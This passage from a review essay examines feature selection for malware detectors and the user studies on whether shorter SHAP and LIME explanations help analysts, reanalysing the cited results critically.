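| Second sample | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the first sample, A is slightly better and gets all the weight. Once the model uses A, adding B would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. A few different programs in the second sample are enough to make the model use B instead. The two models make similar predictions, but SHAP would attribute the first model's predictions to A and the second's to B.

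Decision trees behave similarly when two features are nearly identical. A tree tests whichever one separates the training files better, and the other then adds little. A detector with hundreds of trees may use both, which makes the swap from one to the other less abrupt.

Recursive elimination can instead discard both copies of a feature if it removes many features at once. A linear model with the usual penalty divides the weight between the two copies, so each looks weaker than it is. Removing one feature at a time avoids this problem, because the surviving copy takes over the full weight in the next round.

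This could have happened when Onwuegbuche, Olaoluwa and colleagues (2025) used recursive elimination to cut the features in *MLRan*, a ransomware detection dataset, from 24,162 to 483. They set the step to 0.1. If their code follows scikit-learn's rule, as its notation suggests, each round but the last removed about 2,416 features, and the last cut 2,418 features to 483 based on a single model.

*CAFE-GB* uses Jaccard similarity to measure how much the selected list changes between runs. This is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With 100 features, it was 0.99 for BODMAS and 0.95 for CIC-AndMal2020, an Android dataset, where two lists shared about 97 features. With 300 features, the similarity fell to 0.86.

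The five runs probably all used the same training files, which may be why these lists look so stable. Logistic regression on the full feature set scored exactly the same in every run, which would be unlikely if the files had changed. The test is therefore little help in predicting whether next year's data would produce the same list. Adding up gain over chunks should make the list less sensitive to changes in the data, since a feature that ranks highly in only some chunks still gets a high total. For the same reason, the method can keep both A and B.

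### What small subsets cost in accuracy

Sun and colleagues reduced Android's 135 permissions to 22. They ranked the permissions by the rate above and kept 95, removed rare ones to leave 25, and then dropped three that almost always appeared with another permission. In *Detecção de Malwares Android*, Assolin, Rocha and colleagues repeated the procedure on a public version of the Drebin data and kept 27 of 113 permissions.

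Onwuegbuche and colleagues ran 2,330 ransomware samples and 2,550 benign programs in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and recorded behaviour such as function calls, registry changes and file operations. This gave them 6,467,926 features. They used a mutual information threshold of 0.01 to reduce these to 24,162, then applied recursive elimination.

The table compares the same type of detector before and after selection:

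| Source | Programs | Features | Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10,988 Android apps | 135 → 22 | support vector machine | 91.36% | 91.34% |
| Assolin and colleagues | 15,036 Android apps | 113 → 27 | support vector machine | 93.24% | 90.05% |
| Assolin and colleagues | 15,036 Android apps | 113 → 27 | random forest | 95.94% | 94.64% |
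| Onwuegbuche and colleagues | 4,880 Windows programs | 24,162 → 483 | logistic regression | 97.54% | 98.15% |
| *CAFE-GB* | 134,435 Windows programs (BODMAS) | 2,381 → 100 | LightGBM | 99.77% | 99.72% |
| *CAFE-GB* | about 400,000 Android apps | 9,503 → 100 | LightGBM | 97.95% | 97.91% |

Most of the losses are small, but accuracy doesn't reflect the most important change in SigPID. With 22 permissions instead of 135, the share of malware caught rose from 83.7% to 91.2%, while the share of benign apps wrongly flagged rose from 1.0% to 8.5%. Because half the test data is malware, these changes cancel out in the accuracy figure. Among 10,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, the full detector would catch 84 and raise 100 false alarms, while the small one would catch 91 and raise about 845. Part of this difference may come from where each detector's threshold fell, so a fair comparison would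 fix the false-alarm rate and then count the malware caught.

Sun and colleagues got much better results from 22 permissions with another algorithm, functional trees, which reached 95.6% accuracy with 2.4% false alarms. They don't give its accuracy with all 135. In Assolin and colleagues' data, functional trees fell from 97.3% to 95.4% when the number of permissions dropped from 113 to 27. Assolin and colleagues doubt that the time saved justifies the smaller set. With it, their support vector machine took 2.3 seconds instead of 5.8 on an old laptop.

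The improvement in the ransomware study was six more files classified correctly out of 975 test files, and it appeared only in logistic regression, the model that had guided the elimination. The random forest lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and a single decision tree lost four. Onwuegbuche and colleagues say they cut 6.4 million features to 483 without losing accuracy, but they didn't train a detector on all 6.4 million, so the effect of the first cut is unknown.

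The loss of accuracy on BODMAS is tiny but probably real for that set of files. LightGBM's error rate rose from 0.23% to 0.28%, or about 13 extra mistakes on 27,000 test files. *CAFE-GB* calls the difference statistically insignificant because a Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0625. But the full detector evidently did better in all five paired runs, and 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 is the lowest p-value the test can give with five pairs.

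The smaller feature set hurt a linear model much more. Logistic regression kept its accuracy of about 77% on BODMAS, but its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.80 to 0.67. This drop matters because a linear model on 100 features would be the easiest detector to explain. LightGBM had chosen those features, and it can use a feature in ways that a linear model can't. On the Android data, the linear model started at 95.6% and lost almost nothing.

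Selection can also improve detection. In *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, removing 95% of the function-call features improved results. Mutual information and the chi-square test, another filter that scores features one at a time, worked best overall. Methods that select features for a particular model took more computation and did no better.

Two other detectors combine a small feature set with SHAP. *PAIRED* (2022) cut its Android features by 84% to 35, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022), which implies that it started with about 220. Its accuracy on the CICMalDroid2020 dataset was 97.98%. Wajahat, He and colleagues (2024) used recursive elimination and a random forest in GuardDroid, which had an F1 score above 0.99. These scores show that a detector with few features can work well on its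 test data, but measuring how much feature selection lowered performance would require the same detector's score with all its features.

### Whether the choice holds on other data

A designer who selects features before setting the test programs aside will get test scores that are too high, especially when features far outnumber programs. Suppose the designer has 100 programs and 10,000 features that are all coin tosses. By luck, the best feature will match the label for about 69 of the programs. If the designer picks it using all 100 programs and then tests it on 20 of them, it will seem to be right about 69% of the time, but it will be right only half the time on new programs.

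Onwuegbuche and colleagues avoided the worst of this. They ordered the programs by the date they were first submitted to VirusTotal, used the earliest 80% for training, and selected features after the split. But they split each type of program separately, so training programs of one type may be newer than test programs of another. They also tried ten subset sizes and chose 483 features because that size scored highest on the test programs, which makes the reported score slightly optimistic.

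For SigPID, it is less clear whether the permissions were ranked before or after the data was split. Sun and colleagues ranked them using tables of malicious and benign apps and evaluated the detector by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. They don't describe repeating the ranking for each part. If they ranked the permissions only once, using all the apps, any resulting error should be small because there were only 135 permissions and almost 11,000 apps.

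Rocha, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *MH-FSF*, compared 17 selection methods on ten public Android datasets, using three kinds of detector. Some of the datasets have far more apps of one class than the other, so they also tested versions with equal numbers. These are the average F1 scores for six of the methods:

| Method | Equal classes | Original classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.90 | 0.91 |
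| Recursive elimination | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Information gain (mutual information) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chi-square | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| JOWMDroid | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| SigPID | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The general-purpose methods are practically tied, so the choice among them matters little for detection. SigPID and JOWMDroid, both built for Android malware, did worse than their original papers suggest. The comparison is a bit unfair to SigPID, which was designed for permissions, because three of the ten datasets contain only function calls.

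Rocha and colleagues say the lasso succeeds because it tends to keep one feature from each correlated group, but they give the same reason for its poor result on the Adroit dataset. They didn't test either explanation. Their software also saves the reduced dataset before cross-validation, so the selection step apparently has access to the test files. They report the averages without a score for the full feature set, so the averages can't show how much selection reduces performance.

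The study also selects features separately for each dataset, so it tests whether a selection method works across datasets, not whether a fixed list of features does. Assolin and colleagues provide a small test of a fixed list. A support vector machine using SigPID's original 22 permissions reached 88.2% accuracy on their data, compared with 90.1% for the 27 they selected from that data and 93.2% for all 113. SigPID's list caught 75% of the malware, compared with 88% for all the permissions. It was more accurate than a list of 22 permissions that Google classifies as dangerous, which reached 85.6%.

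Using their 22 permissions, Sun and colleagues detected 91.4% of 1,661 other malicious apps. That collection contained no benign apps, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. In *CAFE-GB*, the researchers split the files at random, so the test programs came from the same period as the training programs, and they state that they did not study change over time. A short feature list does not by itself prevent a detector from failing on new data, since Islam and Khan's permission-based detectors failed on a different collection of apps.

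A selected feature can depend on the machine where the data was collected. One of the 483 ransomware features, for example, records whether a program reads a registry entry whose path includes a long account number. Windows generates these numbers separately for each installation, so this one presumably belongs to the researchers' own test machine. On any other computer the path would be different, and the feature would always be zero. LIME listed this feature as evidence of ransomware for one program.

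### What becomes easier to explain

A smaller feature set clearly helps with sampling. The table uses the default settings of the SHAP and LIME libraries:

| | 2,381 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP coalitions per feature | 2.9 | 22 |
| LIME samples per coefficient | 2.1 | 50 |
| Cells in a table of SHAP interaction values | 5.7 million | 10,000 |
| Usual weight of a LIME copy, with four equally full bins per column | 0.50–0.53 | 0.48–0.55 |

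LIME's coefficients should therefore vary much less between runs. The last row hardly changes, because LIME's default kernel width shrinks along with the distances between copies, so the surrogate is still not very local.

Removing redundant features also leaves fewer correlated features to split the credit for a prediction. Among the 100 BODMAS features in *CAFE-GB*, about three of the 4,950 pairs (0.06%) had a correlation above 0.8. The Android subset had about 15 such pairs, at least one of them perfectly correlated. *CAFE-GB* doesn't give the same figures for the full feature sets, so it isn't clear how much of the low correlation is due to feature selection. Low correlations between pairs also don't rule out links among several features, such as byte shares that must add up to 1.

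With a small feature set, interventional SHAP still mixes values from different files, and some of the mixtures will be impossible in a real file. The analyst still has to choose the background data and the value function. If the full detector relied on a file's age, feature selection is likely to keep the features that reveal age, because they predict the label well.

Selecting features can also make a feature's name misleading. In SigPID's data, WRITE_SMS and READ_SMS appeared together 98.4% of the time, so Sun and colleagues dropped WRITE_SMS. An explanation that lists READ_SMS is accurate about the detector, but an analyst may conclude that the app is suspicious because it reads messages, when the malware in the training data may have been altering them. If the model had kept both permissions, the analyst would at least have known that the app requested both.

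The feature-selection method affects how often this happens. If a filter keeps both permissions, the explanation divides the credit between them but still lists both. The lasso tends to give one permission all the credit, which makes the list simpler but hides the other. It would help to record each dropped feature alongside the most similar feature that was kept, and an interface could show that record beside the attribution.

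In the ransomware detector, the feature with the largest average SHAP value was the text "!this program cannot be run in dos mode". Onwuegbuche and colleagues interpret it as a sign of executables built for modern systems, a common trait of ransomware. But this message is part of a standard stub at the start of most Windows programs, malicious or not, and some build tools write a different message, so the feature may be a proxy for the tool that built the program. It was the main reason the detector gave one benign program an 87% probability of being ransomware. An analyst could do little with that explanation, even though the list of possible features was short.

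Features selected from an EMBER-style table may not have readable names, since well over half of the columns are hashed. *CAFE-GB* renames the columns F1 to F2381 and uses these codes in its SHAP plots, yet concludes that the features are interpretable.

The studies behind SigPID, MLRan, CAFE-GB and MH-FSF measured detection, running time or the stability of the feature list. None tested whether people understand a compact detector better. Wajahat and colleagues credit SHAP scores with making their detector easier to understand, and *PAIRED* also uses SHAP values for its explanations. These papers assume, plausibly, that a smaller feature set is more readable.

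### The conflict with resistance to evasion

Malware authors can evade a detector by changing a program until the detector no longer flags it. Demontis and colleagues (2017) and Melis and colleagues link evenly spread feature weights to resistance to evasion. This is an argument against small feature sets, because a detector with few features has to concentrate its weight on them.

Suppose two linear detectors each give the same malicious app a score of 3.0 and flag anything above 1.0:

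| | Features that contribute | Weight of each | Features an attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact detector | 3 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Detector with spread weights | 30 | 0.1 | 20 |

Removing 20 features from a program without breaking it is usually harder for an attacker than removing two, but the difference is smaller if the features have a common cause. Packing, for example, changes entropy, strings and imports at once, so a detector that relies on many signs of packing may still depend on a single decision by the attacker.

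A feature that is redundant in the training data may still be useful against an attacker. Two features may occur together in every existing program because nobody has had a reason to separate them. Once a detector relies on only one of them, an attacker has a reason to change that one. A detector that uses both may still catch the program, but selection methods designed to remove redundancy discard the second feature.

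If the few features in a compact detector are ones that malware can't do without, an attacker gains little from knowing them. The attacker could still add harmless-looking features to lower the score. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* describes a defence that doesn't require a large feature set. If no weight is negative, adding a feature can't make a program look more benign, but the detector also can't count signs of benign behaviour in a program's favour.

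It is still unknown whether the compact malware detectors above are easier to evade in practice. Onwuegbuche et al. and Rocha et al. leave attacks to future work, and *CAFE-GB* sets adversarial manipulation aside to focus on feature selection. A useful experiment would train a full and a compact detector on the same programs, set both to the same false-alarm rate, and count how many changes an attacker must make to get malware past each one without breaking it.

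## How the number of features shown affects people's decisions

Whether shorter explanations help people can only be settled by watching people use them. Researchers have done this with spam, apartment prices and card payments. Some of them made the model itself small, while others kept a larger model and shortened only the display. (Studies of security professionals at work are a separate body of evidence.)

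### Trust, reliance and accuracy

An explanation can affect several outcomes, which don't necessarily change together. Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Confidence is how sure people are of their decision. Reliance is how often they follow the model's advice. Over-reliance means following that advice when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only on cases where the model is wrong. Accuracy is how often people's final decisions are correct, and speed is how quickly they make them.

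Suppose an analyst reviews 100 verdicts from a malware detector, which is right about 88 files and wrong about 12:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts the analyst follows | 80 of 88 | 82 of 88 |
| Wrong verdicts the analyst follows | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All verdicts followed | 85 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 87 | 84 |

With explanations, the analyst in this made-up example follows the detector more often and makes more mistakes. A designer who measured only agreement with the detector would call the explanations a success. If most of the 12 wrong verdicts are cases where the detector missed malware, the three extra mistakes could do serious damage.

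### Three or seven features from the same spam filter

Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice?*, varied the number of features shown without changing the model. Their random forest classified emails from 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a link or implies urgency. Two hundred people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged 80 emails. They always saw information about the email and the model's verdict, with either no explanation or the SHAP importance of three or seven features, as a graph or a table. The model was right 50% of the time for one group and 88% for the other.

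The number of features shown made no difference to people's overall accuracy. People took longer with the seven-feature table, the longest one, than with no explanation.

When the model labelled spam as harmless, people agreed with the mistake more often if the explanation gave them more information, especially if the model was usually right. However, people caught the accurate model's false alarms more often than those of the model with 50% accuracy.

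The finding on missed spam is cause for concern but imprecise, because each person in the 88% group saw only five missed spam emails, one for each type of display. Stites and colleagues also created the wrong verdicts artificially, by reversing correct verdicts and keeping their features and weights. After a real miss, SHAP would explain the low spam score that caused it and so support the wrong verdict. Real misses may therefore be harder to catch than those in the study.

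The task was also unusually easy to solve with one feature, so four more could add little. The sender's name and address matched in all the harmless emails but only 20% of the spam. Anyone who used this feature alone would have classified 72 of the 80 emails (90%) correctly, which is better than the model with 88% accuracy.

In this experiment, people who scored low on the trust questionnaire took longer to decide but were about as likely as others to follow the model.

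### Two or eight features in the model itself

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) changed the size of the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The small model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

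The small model used two facts about each apartment, and the large model used those two and six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts, and both models predicted the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The design doesn't account for the possibility that a compact detector may be less accurate than the full one.

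People who saw the small model's two-feature formula made the smallest errors when predicting its output.

This understanding didn't lead them to follow the model more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula gave estimates no closer to the model's price than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They reported 0.25 points more confidence in its predictions on a five-point scale, but that difference was not significant in a repeat of the experiment with lower prices. Following the model would have helped, since people's own estimates for ordinary apartments were worse than the model's.

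To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction.

Showing the formula seemed to cause the damage. The number of features had an inconsistent effect for this apartment. The effect was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.29), borderline in the second (p = 0.045) and clear in the third (p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect overall and used only two-feature models in the fourth experiment.

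They suspect information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. The third and fourth experiments support this. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at catching the error. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms had the same effect. Both remedies could be used with a malware detector of any size. An analyst could record a first impression before opening the explanation, and software could warn that a file is unlike the training data.

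The overload account is also some reason to prefer small models. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model, departed furthest from its prices and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. If a designer shows people a model's formula, two features are better than eight. But people who saw no formula followed the model just as well as those who saw the short one.

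### How length affects reading time

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of length using handwritten sets of two, five or ten lines of if-then rules. The study involved no model or display of attributions. The rules supposedly came from a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. After excluding people who failed the practice questions, the researchers had 59 participants for the meals and 69 for the medicines.

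Each extra line added about one second to the response time, although this effect was significant in only one of the two settings after correction for the large number of tests. People also found the longer sets harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may be why the difficulty showed up in response times rather than in accuracy.

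New concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. Each new concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined these concepts separately than when the same conditions were written inside the rule. Similarly, replacing ten features with two group totals makes a malware explanation shorter, but may not make it quicker to read if the analyst first has to work out what "byte-entropy histogram" covers.

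Shortening an explanation can also remove information people need. Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who found that people needed complete explanations to understand a recommendation system accurately. They also cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who found that very detailed explanations in a decision-support system raised clinicians' trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

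### Fraud analysts with six features on screen

Two experiments used the same three professional fraud analysts and the same online retailer's random forest. Both kept the large model and showed only the six largest attributions. They compared this short display with no explanation, so they don't test whether six features are better than 20.

In the earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts card payments that the model was unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The model used 111 features. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, Saabas's older heuristic for tree models.

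In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues then made the task more like the analysts' real job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in normal operation, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The researchers also added explanations made of six randomly chosen features, to check whether the content of an explanation mattered.

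| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (Jesus) | Time (Jesus) | Accuracy (Amarasinghe) | Fraud caught (Amarasinghe) | Time (Amarasinghe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
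| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |

Showing people the model's score lowered their accuracy almost to chance in the first experiment but raised it in the second. The two experiments' results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the earlier study as finding that explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

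Accuracy is a poor measure in the second experiment because only 15% of payments were fraudulent. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a blocked genuine payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The score reduced the number of blocked genuine payments but barely changed the number of missed frauds, so accuracy improved by almost six points while lost revenue hardly changed.

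What happened to confidence is the clearest case of feelings and performance coming apart:

| | Data and score | Data, score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts "sure" of their decision | 24% of cases | over 34% |
| Revenue lost | 8.9% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Time per case | 51 s | 58–67 s |

The increase in lost revenue is small enough to be chance, but the delay is too large to be chance, at least for SHAP, which added 16 seconds per case, and TreeInterpreter, which added 14. An extra 16 seconds per alert would take a team with 200 alerts a day 53 minutes. The analysts were more certain of their decisions, although the decisions took longer and were no better.

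Every analyst worked through the conditions in the same order, so practice could have affected these results. SHAP was the first type of explanation they saw, which may account for part of the delay. Practice is less likely to explain the extra confidence. The random explanations came near the end, when the analysts had the most experience, yet confidence dropped back to about the level for the score alone. The analysts evidently noticed that the random features were useless, but the real explanations helped their decisions no more than the random ones did.

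### Sparser attributions and lower confidence

In an April 2026 study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed four features in every explanation and varied how the Shapley values were calculated. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw explanations from eight Shapley variants or, for comparison, no explanation.

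The results are odds ratios. A value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, except for clarity, where the comparison is with the average explanation. These are four of the variants:

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, drawing each missing feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
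| Background filtered by the model's output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No explanation variant reliably changed people's accuracy, but conditional SHAP and two others substantially raised their confidence. If people felt strongly confident about 30% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 40%.

The study can't rule out moderate effects on accuracy. For interventional SHAP, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.53 to 1.09, so a person who is right 75% of the time without explanations might be right 61% to 77% of the time with them.

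Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report that sparser explanations, in which fewer features hold most of the attribution, went with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that sparse explanations are easier to understand. They measure sparsity by dividing the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 1 if one feature has all the attribution and 2 if four features share it equally.

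The ratio falls as an explanation becomes sparser, so a negative association between the ratio and confidence would mean that sparser explanations went with *higher* confidence. The conclusion that they went with lower confidence holds only if the researchers reversed the scale first, which they don't mention. The comparison between variants weakly supports that conclusion. Conditional SHAP was the least sparse and raised confidence most, but the sparsest variant, with the filtered background, still came out above 1. Either way, everyone saw four bars, so the finding isn't about the number of features on screen. Lower confidence also isn't necessarily bad, if people are less sure of wrong decisions.

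### From spam and card fraud to malware

The displays in these experiments left out far less than a short list from a malware detector would:

| Model | Features in the model | Features shown | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (Stites and colleagues) | 13 | 3 or 7 | 23% or 54% |
| Fraud model (Jesus and colleagues) | 111 | 6 | 5% |
| Risk models (Oliveira e Silva and colleagues) | 6 to 54 | 4 | 67% to 7% |
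| Detector with EMBER-2018 features | 2,381 | 10 | 0.4% |

The features in these experiments were also much easier to understand than those of a malware detector. Most people can tell whether an email has a suspicious link or whether three bathrooms is too many for a one-bedroom apartment, but few know whether a section's entropy is unusual, and nobody can interpret an unnamed import column. A longer list of malware features might slow an analyst down more than the experiments suggest, or the analyst might ignore it.

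Reviewing card fraud is the closest of these tasks to malware triage. The analysts are professionals with a queue of uncertain, mostly harmless cases, and they can check the raw data or pass a case on. But card fraud review is a poor match for reverse engineering, because none of the experiments measured whether an explanation helps someone find the right place in the code.

The best result for small models is that people can predict their output, but this is also the hardest result to apply. An analyst rarely needs to guess a detector's score, because it is on the screen. In a longer version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not show whether explanations would help them with the actual task.

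The finding that people's confidence did not track their accuracy is more likely to generalize than the finding on over-reliance, since the first appeared among professional analysts doing their own job and again in a larger, mixed group. There is less evidence on over-reliance, and it comes mainly from members of the public judging spam. Stites and colleagues caution that expertise and experience with a model will probably change how much people rely on it.

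A short list may also suit malicious verdicts better than benign ones. In a follow-up with simulated users, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared explanations with the features that fraud analysts consider important. For SHAP, the average match was 2.15 for fraudulent payments and 1.22 for legitimate ones, where higher is better. When analysts find no fraud, they regard all the features as similarly important, so cutting the list drastically "may be unnatural", although they might get used to it. Malware analysts probably clear a file in much the same way, by checking many places and finding nothing wrong. The detector labels the malware it misses as benign, so a short list may be least suitable for the files on which over-reliance does the most harm.

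## What happens when security professionals are given explanations

Most people in the experiments on spam, apartments and card payments did not work in security. Researchers have also studied security professionals through interviews, a controlled experiment and logs of one team's work. Most practitioners interviewed said that explanations would help them, but the analysts on the logged team rarely opened the explanations they had.

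### A top-ten list in daily use

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added SHAP explanations to the software of a working incident response team. The researchers were from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and several had also run the spam experiment with three or seven features. The response team's classifier checked PDF files and macros, which are small programs inside office documents. For each file, the new tool drew the ten largest TreeSHAP attributions as bars, red for malware and green for benign.

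Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. They decided whether an alert needed further action and, if it did, promoted it to an "event". The researchers recorded clicks in the background for 36 days before the new tool arrived, when analysts had only an older explanation display, and for 43 days afterwards. Of 2,834 alerts in the two periods, the analysts promoted 17. They opened the explanation in two of nine events before the change and two of eight after it:

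| Period | Classifier's verdict | Analyst agreed | Time the event stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | benign | yes | 121 minutes |
| Before | malicious | yes | 48 minutes |
| After | uncertain | – | 52 minutes |
| After | benign | yes | 1,396 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. Four events are too few to support or contradict that claim, and the logs record only whether an analyst agreed with the classifier, not whether the analyst was right. After the change, only one event had both an opened explanation and a definite verdict, so even a comparison of agreement would depend on a single file. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% would normally take about 200 decisions with explanations and 200 without. At two opened explanations every 43 days, this team would have needed almost 12 years to reach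 200.

The 17 events are also a selective sample, because an alert never became an event if an explanation helped an analyst dismiss it as a false alarm. The times are no more informative. The average rose from 85 to 724 minutes because one event stayed open for about a day, though nobody worked on it for that whole time.

The evidence on trust is weaker still, because only one of the 11 analysts answered the questionnaire. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, nevertheless states in its abstract that the explanations increased trust. In the 2022 version, the researchers wrote only that the tools were intended to increase it.

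The finding that analysts seldom opened the explanations is better supported, although two out of eight is compatible with a long-run rate between 3% and 65%. Part of the reason was that the explanation was in a collapsed menu in a supporting program, while the analysts made their decisions in the incident tracking system. Some analysts said they did not use the tool because they had missed the one-day training.

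Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had been wrong to assume that understanding the model's reasons would help analysts sort alerts. The classifier was one of several detection tools that often gave conflicting results. Other software automatically blocked malware that was easy to detect, so the analysts saw mostly hard cases. For these, examining the file could be quicker than working out why one tool had produced its result.

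The researchers suggest that analysts trusted the model and so felt no need to question it. The logs are equally consistent with analysts giving its verdict little weight. The classifier had called 11 of the 17 files benign, and analysts promoted them anyway, presumably because something else looked suspicious. They eventually agreed with the classifier about ten of the 11, but an explanation of its verdict would not have helped them interpret the other warning sign.

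### What the model's maintainers wanted

Because the responders had little use for the tool, the researchers interviewed three people who maintained the model or supported that work. Maintainers question the model as part of their job. They look for wrong and borderline verdicts, work out whether each file is really malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data.

| | Incident responder | Model maintainer |
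|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this alert need action? | Is the model wrong here, and would this file improve it? |
| Pace | a queue of alerts | retraining every week or month |
| Main source of information | the incident tracking system and the file | the model's output, the file and similar files |
| Use for a top-ten list | little | some, but ten features are too few |

All three said the explanation didn't include the model's confidence in its verdict, which made it hard to judge the output critically. They also pointed out that ten features account for only a small part of a score that depends on hundreds. They suggested an option to see every feature or a chosen set, or at least the number of features the model had used.

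Another suggestion was to show the separate totals for malware and benign, along with the net value, so readers could tell how close the verdict was to "uncertain". Separate totals would address the weakness of top-k lists described earlier.

Some of the requests would also help responders. The feature name "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things to someone who didn't build the model. The tool also didn't show what in the file had triggered a feature, so an analyst had to open another program to find it. Showing that evidence next to the attribution would probably help a responder more than changing the number of bars.

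In the interviews, the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers use those decisions to label new training files, the model could be trained on some of its own mistakes. Nyre-Yu and colleagues caution that three interviews at one organisation don't support general conclusions, but the difference between the two jobs is likely to exist elsewhere.

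### Lower trust in a controlled experiment

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity, who used an AI system to help them block malicious internet domains. Each person worked under only one condition, so practice with one display could not affect the results for another. It could have affected them in the experiments with fraud analysts.

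Explanations didn't increase trust, improve performance or change perceived workload, and participants with security knowledge reported lower trust after using them. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and that seeing the AI's cutoff could make a case seem more ambiguous.

Lower trust can be justified. An expert who learns that a detector relies mainly on a file's timestamp has good reason to trust it less, while a member of the public might not notice the problem. But if the participants had mainly doubted the incorrect verdicts, they should have corrected more mistakes and performed better. Either they doubted correct and incorrect verdicts alike, or they kept following the AI despite their doubts, as the paper's title suggests.

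The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Even if the 139 people were split into just two equal groups, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and more groups would make it less sensitive. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than the four events at Sandia. As in the fraud experiments, explanations changed people's attitudes without improving their decisions.

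People may also lose trust because the explanations contradict each other. In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) used SHAP and LIME to highlight words in Python files for cybersecurity analysts. The model had to recognise files containing machine-learning code. In some files, SHAP marked words as strong evidence for the verdict while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. The researchers had hoped two methods would make the explanations more robust, but the disagreements confused people. Some analysts also expected SHAP and LIME to correct the model's mistakes automatically.

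The highlighting did prompt one user to ask whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which occur in most Python programs. That is a good question for someone maintaining the model to ask. Suh and colleagues reported impressions from demonstrations, without a formal evaluation, so they can't say how often such insights or misunderstandings occur.

### What analysts ask for in interviews

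Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, team leads and developers. They described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

| Explanation | Had met it before | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
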